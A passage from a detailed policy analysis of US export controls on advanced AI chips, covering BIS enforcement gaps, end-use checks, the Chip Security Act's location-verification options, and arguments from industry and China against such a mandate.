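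The Senate has not passed its version, sponsored by two Republicans and two Democrats. Provisions on remote access may still become law through the annual defense bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on December 4, 2026, that congressional leaders had agreed to include them in that bill as part of the AI Overwatch Act. Even with new authority, BIS would still have to find out who rents what.

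### Resale and the records nobody has to keep

BIS has stronger legal authority over resale than information about it. US law binds a foreign reseller even where the "knowledge" standard protects Nvidia and the server builders, but it is harder to enforce. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company on its own, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to indict someone and usually a foreign government to extradite them. A small reseller with no assets in the United States may ignore a fine and start again under a new name. Penalties are therefore hardest to enforce against the resellers who know where the chips went, while the companies with the most to lose from a penalty are furthest from the final buyer.

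BIS has some records, including license applications that list the buyer and quantity, and electronic filings that exporters must submit before a shipment leaves the United States. Those filings don't cover a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia. Even complete records show only the total a company has received, not what it has now. If 4,000 chips went to a data center in Johor and 500 later left by truck, the filings would still show 4,000.

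An inventory log of the chips in the building, by serial number, would expose the difference, but the general record-keeping rules for exports do not require one. BIS did require such logs, with reports twice a year, from data centers it had approved in advance to receive chips without individual licenses. The November rule abolished that program, according to Holland & Knight.

Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS could extend the record-keeping rules to cover inventories, and nothing in the legal commentary on the November rule suggests that it lacks the power. BIS could therefore narrow this information gap by regulation, without new chip features, though the records would still depend on the honesty of the people who keep them.

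### Inspecting a data center in another country

BIS can conduct end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer before or after a shipment to see whether the company is real and whether the goods are where they should be. BIS can make access for inspectors a condition of a license, but it cannot give its officials search powers in another country, so a visit depends on the consent of both the company and the host government. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits.

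BIS has some leverage over governments that refuse checks. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts what the company can receive. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. The penalty falls on the company for its government's decision, so the company has a reason to lobby for access but no recourse if the lobbying fails.

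Once inside, inspectors compare the serial numbers on the equipment with a list of what should be there, so the missing inventory records are a problem here too. The equipment may also be fake. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants allegedly prepared for inspections by setting up non-working replicas of servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. An inspector who had turned on a server and authenticated its chips would have been much more likely to detect the replicas.

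International nuclear inspections ran into a related limit. Avellar and Grunewald recall that inspectors in Iraq in the late 1980s concentrated on the facilities the government had declared and missed a secret weapons program elsewhere. Similarly, a check on a known data center can show that chips are missing, but finding out where they went takes other intelligence. The obstacles here are consent and information, and more inspectors with better access would help with only part of the information problem.

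### Can BIS require a feature in a chip?

The Export Control Reform Act expressly allows BIS to attach conditions to a license, and BIS does so freely, as in the testing and screening requirements for H200 sales to China. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS could also license chips to a foreign cloud company on the condition that it limit how much computing power it sells. A condition that exported chips run location software seems a modest extension of these examples, though none of them requires a manufacturer to change its product.

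A license condition applies only to sales that need a license. BIS could impose one on an H200 going to Shanghai, but not on an H100 going to Germany or to an American-owned data center in Malaysia, because neither sale needs a license. The difficult legal question is therefore whether BIS could issue a general rule requiring an on-chip security feature in all exported chips.

Supporters of such a rule can cite the statute's authorization for the Commerce Department to require "measures for compliance" with export controls, require the identification of controlled items where feasible to ease enforcement, monitor shipments, and take other necessary actions that no law prohibits. A feature that identifies a chip and reports its location fits this language fairly naturally. BIS might also get the same result indirectly by requiring a license for advanced chips everywhere and exempting chips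 that carry the feature. The AI Diffusion Rule had that structure, which shows that BIS once thought it had the authority.

But the act's operative powers cover exports, re-exports and transfers. A rule on chip design looks more like product regulation, and in practice it would also affect chips sold to American buyers, since Nvidia is unlikely to make two versions. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides questions of great economic and political significance. An industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year could plausibly invoke that principle, although courts tend to give the government more latitude on national security.

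The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks, but that doesn't necessarily mean the department lacks the authority to require them now, as opponents can also argue. Legislators may only be tired of waiting for the department to use the powers it has. The Remote Access Security Act, by contrast, amends the list of things BIS may regulate, which suggests that its sponsors thought something was missing from the list.

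The legal case for requiring a feature in an exported chip looks stronger than the case for controlling rentals, because the chip itself crosses a border. A condition in an individual license has the strongest legal basis. A legal case can also be made for a rule covering every exported chip, but using a worldwide license requirement to support it would revive the burdens on companies and allies that BIS cited in dropping the Diffusion Rule.

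### Money, people and computer systems

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the $191 million BIS received in fiscal year 2025. It is unclear how much of the request Congress has granted. Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency as short of money and burdened with outdated technology. They think even the full sum would not close the gap between its resources and its duties.

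In 2023 and 2024 BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia. It carried out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year across all controlled goods, from machine tools to chemicals. Its budget has grown since then, but so has its workload. The November rule alone brings many more license applications and seller reports, and may lead many companies to disclose their own past violations.

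To find diverted chips, BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and the results of its checks. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists these sources in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) and says nobody should expect enforcement to stop all smuggling. He sees its purpose as finding and breaking up the large smuggling rings. BIS has no central registry of chips and their owners that it could search for signs of these rings. Avellar and Grunewald propose building one, along with an online system that would compare sellers' documents with licenses and shipping records and flag mismatches.

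They also want BIS to accredit private auditors who could do much of the checking, since the agency cannot hire fast enough. CSIS addresses the same shortage by calling for more investigators, officials stationed in the main transshipment hubs, and better supply chain analysis, and argues that hardware features cannot replace these. The two proposals are compatible. If chips began reporting their locations, BIS would need more investigators to follow up the alerts, at least until smugglers gave up.

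Extra staff would not settle every case. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. It did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, 2026, after the company had become the subject of a public scandal. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whatever the reason for the delay, the agents already had a suspect, so a location report would have helped them more in proving the case than in finding it.

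### Who can loosen the controls

Critics in Congress say that the executive branch can relax chip controls without asking them, and legally they are right. The Commerce Department has broad authority to block or allow exports of advanced chips without any input from Congress, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. BIS used that authority to drop the Diffusion Rule and open the way for H200 sales to China, and then to tighten the controls in November 2026.

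The anger is partly about the scale of the approvals. Licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 show that the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 11, according to Lau and colleagues. Tencent accounted for 150,000 of them and Alibaba for 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. Because the sales were licensed, the chips could have reached China without smuggling, and location checks would not have flagged them.

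In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a version of the AI Overwatch Act that would give Congress a larger role (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Commerce Department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licenses, and Congress could use that time to block a license by joint resolution. Because a president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers within a month to stop a sale that the president wanted. The notice might matter more than the power to block, since members would learn about large approvals before the sale instead of half a year after it.

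Later versions of the bill would also ban outright the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and a president could not lift that ban simply by changing BIS's policy. Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent, while Eastland, writing three days later, says it would block chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, so on Eastland's description the H200 could still go to China under license.

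Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed approved it on December 3, 2026, so it could be included in the defense bill alongside the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but attached measures are sometimes removed before it passes. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove a measure that would have given American customers first claim on advanced AI chips.

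## The case for requiring location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act, one of the measures headed for the defense bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require a check on whether exported AI chips have been diverted to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Its supporters do not often work together. Four Republicans and four Democrats, led by Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Bill Foster of Illinois, introduced it in the House in May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), the lobbying affiliate of a hawkish Washington think tank. Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads the effort in the Senate. Outside Congress, the campaign includes the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm and the conservative Heritage Foundation, and researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, have supplied part of the technical case. Companies that track sensitive shipments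 also back the bill, as Perlo reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026), but their endorsement counts for less because they would profit from a mandate.

Supporters argue that many chips reach China illegally and that neither sellers nor BIS can detect the diversion. They say location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, even if some smugglers could evade them. They add that the technology already exists and that companies, not the government, would hold the location data.

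### Smuggling that sellers and officials do not see

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024. Nvidia said in October that the known cases of diversion were negligible next to the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Center quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who called AI chip smuggling "just a fact" and worried that what his agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". Supporters don't need an exact number to make their case, because if the agency does not know how much smuggling it misses, it already has a reason to want better information.

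Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes a typical smuggling scheme in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The original seller's documents may all be accurate, so to detect the diversion, someone would have to check whether the chips were still in Malaysia three months later. Sellers have no general duty to do that.

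They also have little incentive to check where chips end up. Nvidia earns its money on the first sale, wherever the chip goes next. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes David Sacks, speaking as White House AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". A legal duty to check would give companies an incentive to do so.

### Why a check that smugglers can beat might still help

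In the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) accepts that perfect security may be impossible but argues that routine checks would still make smuggling more expensive and easier to detect.

A smuggler who uses a shell company to send 1,000 chips from Malaysia to China today has to get them past customs once. With regular location checks, the smuggler would also have to make all 1,000 appear to be in Malaysia at every check. Disconnecting the chips would hide their location, but investigators would have a lead if 1,000 chips from the same buyer all stopped responding in the same month.

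The harder the checks are to fake, the more they would add to a smuggler's costs. If the smuggler must open every server and tamper with every chip, the cost grows with the size of the shipment. If one programmer can write software that fakes the replies, the cost is about the same for ten chips as for ten thousand, and would be trivial for a large smuggling ring. The bill requires the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale, but as part of a later study of stronger mechanisms, so the first requirement could take effect before the estimate is made.

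BIS would also need staff to investigate leads. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes that BIS would need ten more employees under the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO expects very few additional people and companies to face penalties. It was estimating the effect on the federal budget and did not try to predict how much smuggling the checks would reveal, but ten people could not follow up many alerts.

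### Whether the technology is ready

Supporters point out that advanced AI chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, and that developers have demonstrated location checks based on signal timing on Nvidia's H100. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method is accurate to about 50 miles and argues that it would need only a software update. Accuracy of 50 miles is enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, though it might leave doubt about a data center close to a border.

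The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives readily agreed in technical discussions that the company could comply, but never put that in writing. Infobae reported that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as acknowledging that location verification by software is "technically feasible to develop".

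Trade associations want the technology validated globally before Congress requires it. The Center calls this a catch-22 because the same associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. The complaint is fair, but demonstrations on a few chips cannot show how many false alarms a million chips would produce. A pilot program could provide that evidence without a worldwide mandate.

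Nvidia's recent actions have probably helped supporters more than the demonstrations did. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require some foreign AI cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that Nvidia will use it to verify chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia can still object to the details of a mandate, but it will now have a harder time arguing that all checks are impractical.

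### What the bill would require

The most detailed recent version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he drafted for the House defense bill and revised on June 28. It covers chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090, and similar products listed elsewhere on the control list because of other features, such as encryption. It exempts ordinary processors, network switches, and anything not designed or marketed for data centers, so a gaming card would need no check even if powerful enough to fall under 3A090.

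The requirement would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, including those that need no license. It would therefore settle whether BIS can legally demand a security feature on an H100 going to Germany. Chips already abroad would be covered only if someone re-exported or transferred them, so most of the existing stock would be left out at first. The bill also would not direct the department to apply the requirement to chips in the United States. If a smuggler bought servers from a dealer in California and sent them to China under a false label, the chips might never have carried a mechanism, unless manufacturers put the same software on every chip they sold.

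Any of the following could count as a "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with a US headquarters, its subsidiary or another company that the department considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, a server at a known place that times the chip's replies;
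- other methods that the department finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a country of concern.

A US company that relies on signed statements must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. (The bill calls these statements "attestations", but people make them. They are different from the cryptographic attestation that a chip performs.)

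Some supporters describe stricter rules than Huizenga's bill contains. Senator Elizabeth Warren said ahead of a December 3 hearing that every chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to, Eastland reported. Under the bill, an American cloud company in Malaysia might comply without a tag by signing a statement every few months. An air-gapped data center, which has no outside network connection, could comply through inspections. Supporters say this flexibility answers the objection that some secure sites cannot reply to signals.

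Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department choose the method, although Dorsey writes that companies would make that choice. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could demand signal checks from a data center in Malaysia that bought through small resellers, but accept a signed statement from Microsoft in Germany. If the department wanted to do little, it could accept inventories almost everywhere.

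The department would have other ways to soften the requirement. An earlier version contained the qualifier "maximum extent practicable", which BIS could have cited to excuse chips that were too difficult to check. The June text drops that phrase but limits the requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. The requirement must also be consistent with the department's recommendations to Congress, which have to be technically feasible and cost-effective. The department could waive any requirement if it found that the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with the problem of competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

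### Who would hold the data

Supporters assure foreign customers that the bill would not create a government surveillance system. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Center adds that chip operators already record the power use and temperature of each GPU, which can reveal when a customer is training a model, while a location check would reveal only roughly where the chip is. It rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read messages, because a location check would not give anyone access to a customer's data.

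Supporters expect the bill to work this way, but the Commerce Department could collect much more. Both the May 2025 bill and the June 2026 text would allow it to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. The 2025 bill would have let it demand the necessary information from companies with an export license or other authorization. The June text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. CBO, which analyzed the committee's version from March, expects the companies without licenses to have the information readily available and to spend less than $214 million a year in total providing it.

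BIS could use these powers to build the central chip registry it now lacks. The registry would help investigators, but a foreign customer that does not want the US government to know where its chips are would see it as a drawback. Supporters can fairly say that the bill does not require a live feed, but they cannot promise that the data will stay with companies.

### Kill switches and geofencing

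The bill's supporters also say it would not let anyone shut down a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and CSIS describes the draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

Under the clause, nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. A similar clause covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware. These clauses limit what Congress is ordering the department to do. They do not forbid the department from requiring such features under other laws, and another clause preserves its other enforcement powers.

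The department would still have difficulty citing this bill as its authority for a kill switch. A buyer who wanted a lasting guarantee against one would need an outright ban. Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, instead plans to propose next year that advanced chips be required to verify a license before they connect, he told MIT Technology Review, according to Infobae.

### The promise of easier exports

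The case for the mandate is partly commercial. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, BIS must either restrict sales to whole regions, which pushes buyers toward Chinese suppliers, or allow more exports and tolerate more smuggling. If BIS could verify where chips were, it could approve more sales to countries it now considers risky.

The license requirement that the November 2026 rule imposed on Malaysia and four other countries shows how this might work. If location checks could confirm that most chips in Malaysia were still there, BIS would have less reason to suspect every buyer without a US parent.

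But the bill does not promise such a trade. The department would have to send Congress any recommendations it had for relaxing controls on chips that carry a mechanism, but it would not have to act on them. A Malaysian buyer would therefore face the checks at once and might never see the controls relaxed. Location checks also do not show who is renting a chip, and rentals are the other reason BIS worries about data centers in the region. Supporters would have a stronger case for easier exports if the bill gave verified chips an automatic license exception.

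### How the bill changed

The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act*, as Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, was shorter and stricter. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require mechanisms that "implement location verification" on every covered chip before export. It had no clause on kill switches, but directed the department to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work and ways to verify what a chip is computing.

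Later drafts loosened the location-check requirement. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text from July, added audits and company certifications to the list of mechanisms. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, an August draft for that year's defense bill, moved the deadline to one year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited technical help from the Trump administration and comments from industry. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips do not end up with the Chinese military.

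The committee's version differed from the 2025 bill in two main ways. CBO describes a choice among audits, legal statements and location trackers, where the original had specified location verification. The duty to supply information had also spread from license holders to companies that needed no license. The duty to report diversion was still compulsory, according to a summary by the House's China committee in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Huizenga's June text made it optional:

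| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Accepted mechanisms | Those that implement location verification | Audits, signed statements, ping-based checks or other approved methods |
| Reports of diversion to BIS | Department must require them | Department may require them |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | Failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a country of concern |
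| Stronger mechanisms later | Department must require those it finds appropriate | Department may require them |
| Waiver | None | Allowed, with notice to Congress |

The change in what triggers a report could matter as much as the change from "must" to "may". If a server in Malaysia stopped answering, its seller could argue under the 2025 wording that silence is not credible information that the server has moved. Under the June wording, a rule could require a report once the owner has had reasonable time to repair the mechanism. However, the 2025 bill covered diversion to the wrong user in any country, while the June text covers chips that go to embargoed countries and any other countries the department adds.

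### From committee to the defense bill

Before the committee voted, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, an article for an advocacy group, that by mid-July 2026 Senate leaders planned to add to their defense bill the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

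The bills gained urgency that autumn. In late October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed is the Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, according to Lau and colleagues. Foster said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for the bill, which was already in the Senate's defense bill before the scandal. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on November 11 that the administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

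Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cleared the bills on December 3. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little, and they expected congressional leaders to release the defense package within days. She described the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is consistent with the choice of mechanisms in Huizenga's June text. Congress had not yet passed the package, and its final wording was not public.

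If the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026 and the June timetable is unchanged, the Commerce Department must send Congress its recommendations by late July 2027 and publish a proposed rule by late September. The final rule and the requirement would both be due at the end of December 2027. The department would then have until the end of 2028 to finish its first study of stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. Chips exported during 2027 could therefore have no location check unless the seller or a license condition required one.

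## The case against a mandate, and how China and other buyers have reacted

Most of the opposition to the Chip Security Act has come through trade associations. When CSIS examined the debate in 2025, Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed nor endorsed the bill. CSIS found that they were less worried about the engineering cost than about how foreign buyers would view chips with US enforcement features. The associations were blunter. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group, said that its members opposed smuggling but could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing such features into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

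### An untested requirement

Neuffer gave no technical details, but CSIS lists several obstacles. An AI chip can reach outside networks only through its server, and many data centers restrict or block outside connections. Nobody has built the worldwide network of landmark servers that signal checks would need. Large cloud companies also rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may just be switched off. If a company with 100,000 chips kept 3 percent of them in storage or repair, 3,000 would not respond even if none had been stolen.

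CSIS also criticized the bill's earlier six-month deadline, because major changes to a chip's design and manufacture take two or three years. The June 2026 text addresses much of this criticism by allowing a year and accepting inventories or signed statements, neither of which requires anything on the chip. Companies could therefore comply even if signal checks failed, although the law would then achieve much less than its supporters hope.

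Signal checks can still fairly be called untested, because no public trial has covered a large fleet whose owners were trying to cheat. CSIS would first have the National Institute of Standards and Technology review the technology with industry and allies, and would offer easier access to US chips to companies that accept verification voluntarily. A voluntary program would show how often the checks raise false alarms but reveal little about cheating, since smugglers would not sign up.

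### The Clipper Chip and the risk of a backdoor

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that building kill switches or backdoors into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Governments and companies had worked together to remove Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that could expose private data, and he thought it perverse for a government to order new flaws.

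Reber's main historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way for investigators to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government split between two agencies. The agencies would release their halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. Every encrypted call included a block of data that identified the chip and contained the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's key. An investigator with both halves could recover the call's key and listen.

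The receiving device accepted a call only if this block passed a 16-bit check, which has 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The user could then make strongly encrypted calls that the government could not decrypt. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government abandoned the project within a few years.

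Clipper was dangerous mainly because anyone who stole the stored keys could have listened to private calls. A location check doesn't require storing keys that unlock private data. Someone who stole a landmark server's keys could falsely confirm the location of chips that had moved, and someone who broke into the records could learn how many chips a data center held, but neither would get the customer's data or models that way. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that Clipper depended on secret algorithms and special hardware, whereas companies could add location checks openly through a software update.

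Blaze's attack resembles a different problem with location checks from the one Reber had in mind. Blaze found a way for users to cheat the government while appearing to comply, as a smuggler would by forging a chip's replies. He did not break into anyone's calls. Forgery could make a mandate useless, but it would not make honest customers less secure.

A 2020 break-in supports Reber's argument better than Clipper does. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring program. About 18,000 customers installed the update. Orion was only supposed to monitor networks, but it had broad access to them. Location software on every exported AI server would be an attractive target for the same reason.

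The security risk added by location software would depend on its design. Data centers already install Nvidia's drivers and firmware, which have deeper access to a chip than location software needs, so an attacker who could forge Nvidia's updates would not need the location software. But checking location by signal also requires an outside connection, which some sites would otherwise avoid, and creates a record of where valuable chips are. Hoefer (2025) warns in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that such a system could expose sensitive locations more than it protects them. Sites worried about this could use inspections instead, if the Commerce Department allowed it.

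Part of Hoefer's criticism concerns a more ambitious system than the one now before Congress. He argues against real-time tracking with beacons or GPS parts inside the chip, and the current text requires neither. Reber's warning about a single point of failure applies most strongly to a kill switch. An attacker who took one over could shut down data centers, whereas control of a well-isolated location check would mostly let them cause false alarms.

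### The burden on honest companies

Hoefer also argues that the system would burden law-abiding American companies, which would have to install unproven tools, interpret ambiguous rules and explain false alarms, while smugglers carried on behind shell companies. He calls this "regulatory theater". CSIS expects ongoing costs for audits, plans for handling incidents, and coordination among lawyers, engineers and sales staff. It puts the direct technical cost far below the $500 million or more it takes to design a leading AI chip.

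Honest owners would do most of the checking, but their answers would show investigators who hadn't responded. If 95 of 100 data centers in a country confirmed their chips, investigators could start with the other five. Without those answers, BIS tends to treat the whole country as suspect, which burdens honest companies too.

Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a regional hub in Malaysia, makes this complaint. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the November 2026 license requirement puts customers who have already passed screening through "an entirely new layer of compliance" and risks "vilifying an entire region". He was much less concerned about Nvidia's location software and said his company would adopt it if doing so helped customers get approval.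 The Chip Security Act, however, does not guarantee approvals in return for checks. Rudometkin is only one salesman, but he works for the kind of company this objection is about.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a related argument when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China but blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said the chips came "from our customers' customers' customer". That is a good reason not to make Nvidia trace every resale through other companies' paperwork, but it is also a reason to check the chip itself, which doesn't require resellers to keep honest records.

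Nvidia's own inspections show the limits of relying on a buyer's cooperation. Huang testified that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, at one point did not want Nvidia's visitors to look inside its boxes. Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos. A signal check would not have shown what was in the boxes, because a chip can respond only when it is installed and running. It could have shown that chips Megaspeed claimed to be using were not responding.

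### Whether tracking drove China away from US chips

The commercial objection to a mandate is that buyers would turn to rivals' chips. Executives predict that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups say Chinese companies would take the lost business, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The six companies whose letter Perlo described told Congress that better verification would instead increase sales and speed up approvals. Both groups have money at stake, so buyers' actual behavior is better evidence than either forecast.

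In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents and that Nvidia denied any backdoor existed. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users or be shut down remotely. Windows Central links the regulator's concerns partly to American officials' comments about adding trackers to exported hardware. Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act, so opponents are right that a proposal alone can make buyers suspicious.

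The fall in H20 sales had other causes, beginning with the US license requirement of April 2025. When the US government relented in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that the remark offended Chinese leaders and helped turn officials against the H20. By November 2025, Beijing had reportedly barred all foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centers.

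China's policy since then seems driven more by support for its own chip industry than by fear of trackers. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. Officials also reportedly told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Tang and Tran think Beijing may be using imports to meet demand until domestic production grows. Beijing would probably not set a quota for American chips if it believed they contained dangerous backdoors.

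Chinese technology companies have tried to keep buying. Alibaba and ByteDance suggested changes to the conditions that the Commerce Department planned for H200 sales in early 2026, and Nvidia's top lawyer passed on their position, according to a congressional summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The companies negotiated even though the sales came with screening and limits on remote use, which are more intrusive than reporting a chip's approximate location.

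Huawei's rise also began too early for tracking to explain it. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019, the year the United States put the company on the Entity List. US chip controls in 2022 and 2023 gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to support a domestic supplier. According to CSIS, Beijing used those controls to justify large investments in two other Chinese designers, Biren and Moore Threads. A tracking mandate would add one more argument for buying Chinese chips to the many Beijing already has.

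Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero, The Standard reports, so it has few sales there to lose for now. A mandate could still make it harder to win those customers back. Tang and Tran argue that each extra layer of monitoring gives China more reason to rely on its own computing power.

Beijing's complaints in late 2026 concerned access to chips more than tracking. The Chinese commerce ministry said the November restrictions broke understandings between the two countries' leaders and warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. But it extended a pause on its own export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. On November 30, Nvidia announced mandatory location software for some foreign customers. On December 4, a foreign ministry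 spokesman responded to Huang's testimony by objecting in general terms to turning technology into a security issue.

### Buyers in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Europe

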